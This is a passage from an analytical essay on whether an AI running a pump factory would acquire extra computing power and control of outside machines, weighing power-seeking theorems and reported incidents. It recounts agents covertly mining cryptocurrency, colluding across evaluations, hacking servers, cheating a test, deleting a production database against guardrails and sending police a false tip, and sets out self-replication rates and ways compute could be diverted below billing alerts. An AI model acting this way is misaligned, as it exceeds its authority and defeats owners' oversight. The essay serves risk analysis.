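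The 3/4 figure in the small case has the same weakness. If developers have trained a system to accept the final state that action A leads to, it may choose A 99% of the time, no matter how many final states B can lead to.

Thorstad also imagines adding a region called Dreamland, which the system can never leave once it enters. Dreamland has a huge number of connected states, and in each the system does something harmless, such as counting sheep. The counting argument implies that most reward functions would send the system there, and so that developers could make it safe by telling it about Dreamland. A defender could reply that a sensible agent would regard all those states as much the same. But then the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent will do, and gives no reason to expect agents to avoid shutdown either.

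This is a strong objection to using the theorems as forecasts. It weakens premise 4 less, because the argument that the pump factory's AI would seek compute doesn't depend on counting states. The AI's work is planning, and more computation improves planning. Training may even make the AI more likely to seek compute than a random draw would, since trainers reward good schedules and compute helps produce them. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* argues more generally that power-seeking often leads to results that trainers reward, so punishing it whenever they notice it could teach a system to hide it.

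### Useful to have and worth pursuing

Many things are useful to have but not worth the trouble of getting. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow says that being a billionaire would help him pursue his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money and would probably fail.

Thorstad separates three claims that earlier writers tend to conflate: that power would help with many goals, that many agents will pursue it, and, the strongest, that they will pursue it to a catastrophic degree. Thorstad says money would help him too, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

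Premise 4, as stated, is only the weakest of these claims, and premise 5 adds only that the AI *can* obtain compute. The argument therefore also requires that the AI consider extra compute worth the money, time and risk of getting it. For a global catastrophe, the AI must continue to consider more compute worth getting as the amounts become very large.

Gallow tests the inference that an AI will pursue whatever is useful to it by imagining a superintelligence called Sia, whose desires are drawn at random. In a single choice between two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either, even if one of them is renting processors. This is because Gallow allows Sia to like or dislike the act itself, and across all possible desires, the likes and dislikes cancel out.

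When choices come in sequence, Gallow does find a bias towards acts that leave more choices for later. Suppose Sia can take today's prize or wait for tomorrow's, and the game ends when she takes one. She should take the first prize only if she prefers it to every later one, which is unlikely when there are many. The same reasoning gives 3/4 in the small case. Gallow also finds biases towards acts that leave less to chance and towards keeping Sia's present desires, but none towards acquiring resources.

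A bias towards options that lead to further choices would not reliably make Sia favour her own survival, let alone more processors. If playing Russian roulette led to further choices and the safe option ended the game, a Sia with randomly chosen desires would tend to play.

Computing power is a resource because it improves the results of many later decisions. A factory AI that makes 400 decisions a day could use the same extra processors for most of them. Gallow's result is a good reason not to expect every possible mind to seek resources, but it relies on a general model of acts and desires that leaves out this feature of computing power.

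Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, partly defends the claim that more computing power serves many goals. He assumes that an agent cares only about final outcomes, and compares the sets of probabilities it could give those outcomes from different positions. If one position lets the agent do everything another does, and also shift the probabilities further in every direction, an agent that maximizes expected value will prefer it whatever its goals are, unless it is indifferent between all outcomes. Tarsney names compute, money and energy as all-purpose resources that might give an agent this kind of advantage, though he admits that this takes quite a bit of idealization.

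An agent that prefers more computing power will also accept some risk to get it. Suppose the factory AI values outcomes from 0 to 1. It expects 0.90 with its present computing power and 0.91 with more, but it gets 0 if the owner catches it taking the extra processors and shuts it down. It should take them only if (1 − *p*) × 0.91 > 0.90, where *p* is the chance of being caught, so *p* must be below about 1.1%. An AI that is already doing well by its own standards therefore has little reason to take the risk for slightly better schedules, though an AI whose goal is going badly has more reason to.

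Tarsney also proves that no ranking by power can cover every choice. An agent that is easy to please mostly needs protection from a few terrible outcomes, while one that is hard to please needs ways to reach a few excellent ones, so we can't predict which of two positions an agent would choose without knowing which kind it is. He expects convergence to predict behavior best when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, and much less well when it has strong rivals. The pump factory starts out among strong rivals, surrounded by foundries, banks and competitors.

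Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne have a related doubt about how strong the desire is. A country, they point out, may seek power without destroying its competitors, because it may place at least some value on the welfare of people elsewhere. Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* objects that the argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and that existing accounts do not meet this need. That objection hardly matters for a scheduler, because the owner can run it with and without the extra processors and compare the bills.

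### What another $10,000 of compute is worth

Suppose spending an extra $10,000 a month on compute cuts the pump factory's $6 million purchasing bill by 0.5%, saving $30,000. A second $10,000 cuts it by a further 0.1%, saving $6,000. An AI that takes the cost of compute into account buys only the first $10,000 worth, even if nobody has set a limit, because the second would lose $4,000.

If each block saves a fifth as much as the one before, the figures continue like this:

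| Extra block of compute | Monthly saving | Saving minus $10,000 cost |
|---|---|---|
| First | $30,000 | $20,000 |
| Second | $6,000 | −$4,000 |
| Third | $1,200 | −$8,800 |
| Fourth | $240 | −$9,760 |
| Tenth | $0.02 | −$9,999.98 |

When compute is free to the AI, only the middle column matters, and every figure in it is positive. Compute is sometimes free, such as when the company's own processors are idle at night. Using them harms nobody until another department needs them.

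In other cases the AI's objective omits the cost of computing power. If the owner scores the AI only on the purchasing bill, and the IT department pays for the cloud account, the AI has a reason to take the tenth block, which saves two cents and costs the company $10,000. Including the cloud bill in the score helps, but only for compute billed to the factory. An AI that took processors without paying, as the ROME agent did, would not raise its factory's reported cost per pump.

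Even free compute doesn't always improve decisions. Tarsney connects his results to Good's theorem, which states that free information never has negative value for an agent that maximizes expected utility. Such an agent allows for errors in its information. A factory AI that assumes its simulations are accurate doesn't allow for their errors, so a larger search may mislead it more.

If the AI's goal has no upper limit, the calculation changes because the AI has reason to expand the business. Suppose it aims to make as much profit as possible, and the factory grows until its purchasing bill is $60 million. The same percentages now save $300,000, $60,000, $12,000 and $2,400, so the AI buys three extra blocks. At $600 million it buys four. The business has grown a hundredfold, but the extra compute worth buying has only quadrupled. A larger factory is also harder to schedule, so the true figure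 would be higher, but an unlimited goal doesn't by itself create unlimited demand for compute.

How much computing power an AI has reason to acquire depends on how fast the returns from adding more fall. They fall quickly when the AI uses the extra power to refine one schedule, and much more slowly when it uses it to run copies of itself that each do a new job. If a copy costs $10,000 a month and earns $12,000 by running another production line, the AI has a reason to keep adding copies until it runs out of customers, machines or suppliers. In the November 2026 trial of AI-run businesses, all fifteen lost money even before the cost of running the models, so extra copies would not have paid for themselves there. A highly capable AI might do much better. Owners can check in their accounts whether copies of an AI earn more than they cost, and we would learn more about the demand for computing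 power from that than from another theorem about random goals.

### A goal of 40,000 pumps

An owner who worries about unlimited goals might ask for exactly 40,000 working pumps this month. The AI then gains nothing by making more pumps, but it can still have reason to become more certain that it has met the target.

Taylor's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* illustrates this with a robot whose only goal is for there to be a sandwich in the room. Walking over and making one might succeed 99.9% of the time. Somebody could still switch the robot off, so a plan that also makes interference less likely might raise its chance of success to 99.9999%. The robot prefers the second plan because it is more likely to succeed and nothing in the robot's goal counts against it.

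Suppose the pump factory has a 95% chance of making the 40,000 pumps. One extra block of compute raises the chance to 99%, a second to 99.9% and a third to 99.99%. An AI whose only goal is to maximize the probability of success would acquire all three blocks, and then a fourth. If the AI also counts money, and missing the target costs the month's profit of $800,000, the first block is worth $32,000 and the second $7,200, so at $10,000 a block it would buy only the first.

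In an old example, an AI turns a planet into computers to settle the Riemann hypothesis. If its goal were only to find a proof, it could stop once it had one, but if its goal were to be as sure as possible that the proof is right, it could keep checking it on more machines.

Taylor and colleagues use the term *mild optimization* for designs in which a system stops once it has achieved its goal pretty well. For example, the owner might tell the factory AI to accept any plan with at least a 99% chance of success. Once the first extra block of compute gave it such a plan, the AI would have no reason to buy another.

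The AI would have no reason to refrain from using more compute, because a plan that uses every processor in the building passes the 99% test too. The owner therefore needs a further rule for choosing among acceptable plans, such as taking the one that uses the least compute, or choosing at random from the better actions, as quantilizers do. The AI also has to estimate for itself whether a plan passes the test. If it must be sure that the estimate is right before it stops, it again has a use for more compute.

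## How AI systems could obtain computing power

The first half of premise 5 is that an AI with a use for another $10,000 of compute can get it. The factory AI can plainly get some compute, since it rents processors every Thursday night with its owner's approval. It is doubtful whether the AI could get far more than its owner would approve and keep it long enough to matter.

### Buying, diverting and taking

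The factory AI could buy computing power with money it is allowed to spend. It could divert machines the company owns or rents to a purpose nobody approved. Or it could use other people's machines without permission, which is usually a crime.

The AI could buy computing power without using the cloud account. Suppose a server with eight processors costs $300,000, or 5% of a month's purchasing. Running day and night, it would supply about 5,800 processor-hours a month. Renting those hours would cost $14,600, so the server would pay for itself in under two years if electricity is cheap. The AI could also pay a consulting firm for finished schedules. The consultant's processors, which are part of the AI's reach but not its access, would do the work. The invoice would list a service, so an owner who counted only the company's own processors would miss this compute.

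Diverting the company's own processors costs the AI no money. Suppose the company's engineers have 40 processors for simulating water flow and use them ten hours each weekday. When the engineers aren't using them, those processors could supply about 20,500 processor-hours a month, slightly more than the whole cloud budget could buy.

There is no inherent limit to how much computing power the AI could get by taking over other people's computers, but it would have to find ones with weak security, and their owners would want to remove it as soon as they noticed. This is also the only method that could bring the police to the pump factory.

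### Why a factory AI has a head start

An AI that runs a factory would have access to a company bank account, a delivery address and ordinary reasons to order hardware, all of which a chatbot lacks. Without them, an AI can get stuck on something as small as buying a phone number, which the factory AI would charge to the company. Anthropic describes a security exercise that was accidentally connected to the real internet, in which Claude Mythos 5 needed a phone number to register an email address. It tried to use other people's payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a number. When that failed, it found a free email service instead.

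Cloud providers usually ask a new customer for a payment card and proof of identity, and they limit how many powerful processors a new account can rent. Providers use these checks to prevent fraud and unpaid bills. The pump factory is a real company with years of paid invoices, so the factory AI passes the checks without lying. A provider has no obvious way to tell whether the owner would have approved an order.

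The AI also has believable reasons to buy processors, since the factory needs them for scheduling and for the cameras that check castings for hairline cracks. A plant manager would expect an order for eight processors but would probably ask about one for 800.

These methods all depend on the authority in premise 1. In Project Vend, only a person could make payments, so the AI would have needed that person's help to buy compute. The AI-run businesses of November 2026 had debit cards, but $1,000 buys only 400 processor-hours at $2.50 each.

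### Tests of autonomous replication

Researchers have mostly studied a harder case, an AI that has to support itself with no company behind it. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, called the ability to do this *autonomous replication and adaptation*. A system has it to the extent that it can make money, use it to get more computing power, install itself on new machines and improve itself, and switch strategies when one fails. Their definition doesn't require the system to steal its own *weights*, the learned numbers that make up a model, because somebody else might leak them.

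"Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks" (2023) tested four agents, three built on versions of GPT-4 and one on an early Claude, on 12 tasks. The easiest was to find a password in a set of files. Harder tasks included setting up an open model on a rented server, using a cloud account the agent was given, and getting a student's login by deception, with the student's prior consent to take part. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. They often made sensible plans and carried out many of the steps, but they could not recover when something went wrong. One agent researched the wrong person, who had the same name as its target. Agents also often failed to open accounts with services such as email providers.

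These findings are now out of date, and Kinniment and colleagues warned that the results gave little assurance about the next generation of models. The tests measured ability, not willingness. When a model refused a task, a person replaced the refusal with a sentence agreeing to do it.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) developed a larger set of tests called RepliBench. Its 20 evaluations include passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying compute from a cloud provider. On the 11 evaluations that AISI tracked over time, the best model of early 2023 had a success rate below 5%, and by summer 2025 two models had success rates above 60%.

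Models did best at obtaining money and compute. They struggled to copy themselves onto the new machines and to keep access to those machines. AISI judged them unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete every stage in order without anyone noticing. An AI with an independent 60% chance of completing each of four stages would complete all four about 13% of the time. The test tasks were also simpler than the real ones.

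The stages that models handled poorly matter less at the pump factory. An AI that rents processors through its owner's account doesn't have to hide on them, because the account stays open as long as somebody pays the bill. To get computing power by paying for it, a factory AI would need the stages that models already handled best in 2025, and its owner has completed most of those for it.

### Copying a model across a network

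Palisade Research, a safety organization, tested the later stages directly in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). It had agents break into other computers on a network and set up a working copy of a model there, along with its instructions and tools. Every target had a security weakness for the agent to find.

| Model making the attempt | Success rate |
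|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 6–19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81% |

The two Qwen models are open, so anyone can download their weights. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were copying Qwen's weights, not their own, which their developers keep on private servers. A factory AI built on a closed model could likewise put a weaker assistant on a machine it had taken over, but not a copy of itself.

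Air and colleagues also found that a successful copy could go on to attack a new target. If each copy makes *k* attempts and each attempt succeeds with probability *q*, it produces *kq* new copies on average, and the chain tends to grow only if *kq* is greater than 1. At a 33% success rate, three attempts per copy give 0.99, so the chain eventually dies out. Four attempts give 1.32, which makes the tenth generation about 16 times as large as the starting one. If defenders then remove half of the copies before they make any attempts, the average drops to 0.66 and the chain dies out.

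Most computers on the internet are better protected than the targets in this experiment. If the success rate against real-world computers were 1%, each copy would need more than 100 attempts to replace itself, and somebody could notice any of the failed ones. The experiment is good evidence that current models have the skill to copy themselves, but much weaker evidence of how far a chain of copies would spread.

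### The ROME agent

The clearest reported case of an AI diverting processors happened by accident, while developers were using reinforcement learning to train ROME, an agent for software work. *Let It Flow* (2025), Alibaba's technical report on ROME, says that Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers early one morning. The violations included attempts to reach the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining, which uses processors to earn digital coins.

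The developers first suspected a configuration mistake or an outside intruder. But the alerts recurred at irregular times across several training runs, and when the developers checked their records, they found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. They found in the logs that the agent had, on its own initiative, used some of the training processors for cryptocurrency mining and, in one instance, opened a remote-access connection to an outside address. Neither action was requested in a prompt or needed for the agent's tasks.

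The incident supports part of premise 2, because some of the agent's attempts reached real processors and a real network that the developers thought they had sealed off. It also shows that an AI can divert compute without anyone suggesting it.

The motive is much less clear. *Let It Flow* calls the behavior "instrumental side effects" of using tools under reinforcement learning, but mining is instrumental only if the coins help with something, and they would not have helped ROME finish a coding task. The account doesn't mention who would have received the coins, how many episodes involved mining or what the agent's reasoning was. The agent may have had some use for money, or it may have read many descriptions of people mining on servers they had broken into and reproduced the pattern when it found itself on a server with processors. The second explanation seems more likely because coins are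 no use to an agent whose episode is about to end, but no published evidence confirms either one.

ROME's cryptocurrency mining also differs from the pump factory scenario because ROME used compute to get money, whereas the factory AI would spend money, or take a risk, to get compute. The developers discovered the mining through network traffic, not the training results. If the factory AI ran extra schedules on the engineers' idle processors, a firewall would not flag it because no traffic would leave the company.

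### The agents that pooled their processors

The larger case is the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company had meant its agents to work separately and without internet access. During training in May, some of them began leaving messages for one another in an internal software service. By July, agents were using it to share discoveries and divide up work during a security test, which OpenAI says let them "pool work and computing power across separate evaluations." Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) puts the number of agents involved at about 1,200 over one week.

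The agents gained few processors of their own, but they diverted computing time on a large scale. OpenAI had assigned each agent's time to one task, and many agents spent it on shared projects instead. Some stopped reasoning about their own tasks and looked for access, information and login details that might help the group. This behaviour is the best evidence so far of AI systems pursuing instrumental goals in practice.

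The agents also used outside machines. On July 9 one of them took control of a program that a customer was running at Modal, a cloud company. It was looking for an answer to its test question and found none, but it kept its access for later attacks. Modal denies that its own systems failed. According to Claims Journal (2026), the company said the customer had set up an interface that let anyone on the internet run code. Over the following days agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

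The agents did this for a test score. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Most of the agents already had the right answer by cheating, but they wrongly believed the grader would also check how they had found it. They hacked for days more without raising their scores.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* calls the case "a clear instance of unauthorized resource acquisition." That is fair if resources include internet access and passwords. The description fits compute less well, because the agents acquired some along the way but did little to keep it.

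### How often models try

Headline claims about such behavior sometimes overstate the findings. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whether the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a *rogue deployment*, a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they "plausibly" had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not the means to make it highly robust. The podcaster Robert Wiblin left out "plausibly" and added that the models would be pursuing their own goals, such as acquiring more compute.

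METR worded its claims more carefully, but its evidence also has limits. Any of the four companies could have quietly withdrawn before approving the use of its private information, and METR left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* attributes a model's motive for grabbing computing power to training that rewards aggressive problem-solving. On this account, the factory AI would look for processors as a way to solve a problem, just as it would look for a cheaper trucking company.

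Anthropic has the best figures on how rare serious cases are. It searched roughly 481 million transcripts of its models' work for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first scan flagged, and found four incidents in which a model broke into outside systems. All four took place in security exercises in which the model was told to attack something. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned task, and it thinks such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use. The search would have missed a model that wasted the company's own processors, since that requires no internet access.

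When Anthropic recreated one of these situations in simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. By contrast, AISI (2026) found that in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks on outside software more often than the company's earlier models did.

The security exercises probably overstate how often a factory AI would break into anything, because its job is to make pumps, not to attack networks. ROME and the first OpenAI messages are closer to its situation because they came from ordinary training. The documented cases show that AI systems can divert and take compute, sometimes unprompted. They do not yet show that any system has tried to accumulate it, and none describes an AI that gathered processors outside a test to run more copies of itself.

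### Bills, monitors and scarce chips

The pump factory's finances limit how much computing power its AI could buy. If the AI spent the entire $6 million purchasing budget on compute, it could rent about 3,300 processors for a month, but the factory would have no castings and would soon stop. If the AI kept the factory running, it could spend at most the $800,000 profit, enough to rent about 440 processors for a month, and the owner would want to know why the profit had disappeared.

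The computing power available to the factory's AI is plenty for scheduling but far too little to build a new frontier model. Suppose training one takes 100,000 processors. At $2.50 an hour each, the factory's monthly purchasing budget would pay for 24 hours. Even with more money, the AI might not get the newest chips, because large buyers reserve them well in advance and a pump company would have low priority.

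Diverted and stolen machines are scattered, and the connections between them are slower than those inside a data center. They can run many small, separate jobs, such as testing schedules or running copies of a small model, but they are poorly suited to one very large model whose parts must exchange data constantly.

If the factory AI is a closed model, its developer is another obstacle. Every extra copy runs on the developer's processors and appears on the developer's bill, and the developer can refuse to serve it. The AI could use an open model instead, and might lose only a modest amount of capability. AISI found that recent open models performed about as well on security tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

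Monitoring works, but it often catches problems late. In AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents began acting outside the limits of a test on July 25, and a general network monitor raised the alarm on July 28. AISI's staff then stopped every run within an hour. At OpenAI, one team saw an agent using the message board in late May. In early July the agents caused an outage, but the people who dealt with it didn't know how significant the messages were. OpenAI began shutting the activity down only after another alert on July 19. A pump factory would probably respond more slowly than these organizations, which specialize in AI.

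The factory has one advantage over them in that its accountant reads the cloud bill. Suppose an alert goes off when the monthly bill exceeds $50,000 by a fifth. An AI that stayed just under that threshold would gain almost $10,000 of compute a month, or fewer than six processors running continuously. The bill doesn't cover the engineers' idle machines or the consultant's, so somebody would have to check those separately.

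### What a 13-fold fall in cost would change

Several of these obstacles are about price, and prices are falling. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Some costs have fallen much faster. The cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents.

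Suppose one copy of the factory AI needs 16 processors. The cloud budget pays for about 27, which is enough for one copy. If the cost of running an AI of the same ability fell 13-fold a year, the same budget could run about 22 copies after one year and nearly 290 after two. A $10,000 purchase, too small to trigger the accountant's alert, would buy as much computing ability as $130,000 had the year before. A spending limit set in dollars would therefore allow more every year unless somebody lowered it.

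The estimate is for benchmark scores, and a cheap model that matches an older one on a science test may still be worse at running a factory for months. It also applies only to the cost of running AI models. The factory AI's Thursday-night simulations are ordinary calculations, which become cheaper only as processors and simulation software improve. The falling cost of running models would therefore mostly help an AI run more copies of itself, and would help it much less in producing better schedules.

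Cheaper AI also helps the owner, who could pay for a second system to check every order. But the factory AI is highly capable compared with skilled people, a standard that doesn't rise as the best models improve. The first such system may need so many scarce processors that only a few companies can run it. If costs kept falling at roughly Epoch's rate, this limit would provide protection for perhaps two or three years.

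## Control of machines outside the factory

Extra processors would let the factory AI plan better and run more copies of itself, but they can't do physical work such as melting iron or lifting pallets. According to the second half of premise 5, the AI can also control machines its owner never meant it to run.

The AI's scope covers the factory's own 200 machines. Its access also includes the sister plant's furnaces, say 12 of them, because its copied login works there too. Its reach is much wider and includes the foundry's melting line, the repair firm's tools and any truck whose owner will take the job.

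Access lets the AI operate a machine directly, whereas reach depends on other people running machines for it. With access to the sister plant, the AI can turn up a furnace there at three in the morning without anyone's agreement. To have the foundry run a furnace at that hour, it needs the foundry's owner to accept the price, call in a shift and stay willing until the job is done. Access works faster, but reach covers many more machines, for as long as other people cooperate.

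Control could spread through permissions broader than the job needs, connections to other firms' systems, instructions to other AI agents, contracts, and new machines.

### Permissions broader than the job needs

Firms often give software too much access because it saves trouble. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with security agencies from four other countries, describes a fictional company that has an AI agent approve purchases. To avoid delays, the company gives the agent wide access to its finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only on the first day. The guidance calls this excess access "scope creep," although the company has not changed what it intends the agent to do.

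In late April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, which is a separate copy of a system for trying out changes. *Claude-Powered Cursor AI Agent Deletes an Entire Company Database in 9 Seconds* (Willing, 2026) reports that the agent ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at the company's cloud provider. It used an access token from an unrelated file, which turned out to have blanket permissions. The volume held the live database, and deleting it also deleted the backups. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes a 30-hour outage and significant data loss.

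The agent was supposed to work only on the staging copy, but it could reach everything the token gave access to. It also had instructions not to run destructive commands unless asked, according to Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*. It was trying to get past an obstacle in a routine task, and nothing suggests that it wanted more control. The factory AI might do the same if castings were late and it found that it could start the furnaces across the road. That would probably break company rules but no law, since both plants have the same owner. Only someone who knew the furnaces were supposed to be cold would find it strange.

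Instructions also failed in February 2026, when Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email. She gave it access to her whole account but told it only to suggest deletions and wait for her approval. It started deleting messages, and she couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer running it. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) says the instruction appears to have been lost when the agent condensed a very large inbox to fit its working memory. The same setup had worked for weeks on a smaller test inbox. If the agent had only had permission to read messages, it could not have deleted them even after losing the instruction.

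It is difficult to say how often AI agents exceed their authority. SmarterArticles reports that researchers at Northeastern and Carnegie Mellon found agents acting outside the authority their users had granted in 19.2% of several thousand test runs. That rate depends on which tasks the researchers chose, and a factory AI that overstepped that often would soon be replaced. In a survey by the security company Salt Security, nearly half of security and technology professionals confirmed or suspected an unauthorized action by an AI agent in the past year, but that figure includes suspicions that may be wrong. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents did damage with no attacker involved. Although Cyera sells protection against such damage, its count establishes that these failures are more than a few anecdotes.

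### Connections to suppliers and customers

Suppose a foundry lets large customers, including the factory, enter orders directly into its scheduling software, which automatically moves rush orders up the queue. The factory AI can then change what the foundry melts on a given day by placing a rush order, without speaking to anyone there. This is lawful because the foundry offers the connection, and the order would look like ordinary business.

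The factory's pumps could also connect the AI to the places where they are installed. Some industrial products report their condition to the manufacturer over the internet, and some accept new settings the same way. If one in ten of the factory's pumps did both, the factory would ship 4,000 connected pumps a month, and after five years there would be 240,000 of them in waterworks, hospitals and office basements. Collecting data on wear is a normal service. If the AI changed the speed of a customer's pump without being asked, it would probably break the service contract, and perhaps the law, but the customer might mistake the change for a software update.

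The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* in 2025. Operational technology means computers that monitor or move physical equipment. The document recommends asking vendors whether their products can work without constant access to the vendor's cloud, and getting control over when AI features are on. A waterworks that follows this advice would protect itself from the AI at the factory that supplies its pumps, even if it didn't know the AI existed.

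Small incidents of this kind have already happened. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes an AI assistant that was supposed to book gym classes for its user. It altered the gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the removal. The user had not approved either step.

*AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* (Cross, 2026) summarizes three cases involving Anthropic's own agents, which the company disclosed in October 2026. One agent used a flaw in a state website to get data without paying. Another submitted a federal form against instructions. A third sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. The tip is the most relevant to control of machines outside the factory, because police accept tips from anyone and may send officers and cars in response. An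 AI can therefore try to direct other people's machines without a login or money, although such a lie is a crime and is unlikely to work for long.

### Instructions to other AI agents

If the trucking company has its own AI agent for dispatching, the factory AI can get trucks by messaging that agent, without having access to the trucks themselves. For example, it can ask for three trucks at the loading dock by noon, and the dispatching agent can send them. Most such messages would be lawful and routine, since the two agents are meant to place and accept orders.

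The dispatcher might do things for the factory AI that the dispatcher's owner would have refused. Security specialists call a program a *confused deputy* when it uses its authority on behalf of a party that has less authority and is giving it instructions. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance warns that trust can pass from agent to agent, so that a fault in one affects others that rely on it. Agents may also start sub-agents or pass tasks along a chain that the people in charge can't easily see. If the factory AI sends a request to a freight agent, which passes it to a warehouse agent that moves a crane, the crane's records may show only the warehouse agent's instruction.

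The OpenAI agents that shared a message board acted on one another's messages, but they ran on one company's systems and were working on the same test. Agents that belong to different firms have reasons to disagree, as when the vending model undercut the minimum price it had proposed. A dispatcher rewarded for profitable trips would have reason to check who was paying for the three trucks. The factory AI would have more influence if many firms used copies of the same model, because if one copy agreed to a request, the others probably would too.

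### Contracts with people and firms

The factory AI already controls outside machines through contracts. When it orders 9,500 castings, it decides what the foundry's furnaces will do for several days, and the foundry's owner welcomes the order. The AI exceeds its scope only when it uses this control for a purpose outside that scope.

The AI could use machines outside the factory by paying machine shops for work, without needing a password for any of the machines. Suppose a shop charges $80 for an hour on a lathe. If the AI spends $300,000 a month on such work, or 5% of its purchasing budget, it gets 3,750 hours, enough to keep 21 lathes busy for one shift every working day. It could also divide a job among 30 shops, each making one part. Manufacturers routinely do this, and shop owners rarely ask what a part such as a bracket is for.

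Buying work in this way is lawful unless the AI deceives someone or orders something illegal, and it looks more like ordinary business than anything else on the list. An Anthropic employee objected to Claudius's onion contract because it was unlawful. The employee would have had less reason to object to a lawful order at a fair price.

Contracts are also the easiest form of control to end, because contractors stop running their lathes for the AI when the payments stop. The owner has a legal reason to check what the AI is signing, since regulators seem unwilling to blame the software. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, describes how Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, refused to treat AI agents as independent actors, and argues that responsibility will fall on the people who granted the authority. But an owner who reads a one-page weekly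 summary may not learn about a contract until a dispute starts.

### New machines

An AI with authority over purchasing can buy new machines, such as lathes, as well as materials. It could also have the factory's existing machines make parts for new ones. If the owner told it to "run the machines in the factory," that instruction covers each new machine as soon as somebody plugs it in. The AI could therefore gain control of more equipment without the owner ever deciding that it should.

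This kind of growth is slow at first. One percent of the purchasing budget is $60,000 a month, enough to buy a $120,000 lathe every two months. After five years the factory would have 30 more machines, an increase of 15%. They would need floor space and electricity, and the plant manager would see them every day. Buying equipment is lawful and normal for a growing factory, so the purchases would stand out only if the factory didn't have enough orders to justify them.

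The type of machine the AI controls matters more than the number. A lathe makes parts, but a mobile robot with a good arm could load other machines, turn their dials and press their buttons, so the AI could use it to operate equipment that has no network connection.

### Stuxnet and Triton

Software can physically damage industrial machines, as the Stuxnet computer worm did at Natanz in Iran. The worm, which researchers discovered in 2010, reached the controllers of the plant's uranium centrifuges. It changed their speed while operators saw normal readings, and analysts estimate that it destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. The plant's control network had no internet connection, so the worm probably arrived on a removable drive.

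The Triton malware, discovered in 2017, got into the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. These controllers are separate computers that shut equipment down when a temperature or pressure becomes dangerous. They detected a fault and stopped the plant, and nobody was hurt.

People planned and directed both attacks, so neither is evidence that an AI would try anything similar. They do show that software can harm more than data. Such attacks can also be narrow. Stuxnet spread to many thousands of other computers but did no comparable damage there, because its builders had designed it for one particular arrangement of machines. Researchers widely attribute it to the United States and Israel, which had the resources to study that arrangement in detail.

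### The Binance theft

On October 29, 2026, attackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) gives the company's account. The attackers began in June by compromising an engineer's computer. Binance replaced it, but the attackers had already learned whom he worked with. In September they sent a second engineer a fake job offer and a coding test that contained malicious software. On October 20 they used his compromised computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to gain control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to empty the wallets. By November 3, about $2.85 billion of the money had been frozen or intercepted. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it.

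Human attackers chose the target and every important step in this theft, though headlines about the AI tool make it sound like another agent that went beyond its instructions. The PocketOS agent, by contrast, deleted the database without an attacker being involved. Ori Segal, a security executive interviewed in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, thought the tool was the only new element. The other steps, which included reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission, needed no AI.

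The distinction affects which remedy would help. Better training would not have been enough at Binance, and a factory AI with exactly the right objective could likewise still be hijacked. Keeping criminals out would not have helped PocketOS. Narrower permissions would help in both cases because they limit what an agent can do, whoever is directing it.

The Binance attack is therefore weak evidence of whether a factory AI would seek control of outside machines, but it shows that an internal AI tool can help someone get from one computer to others. The factory AI could itself be the outside attacker if it found a way to misuse the trucking company's dispatcher as the attackers misused Binance's tool.

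### What each defense blocks

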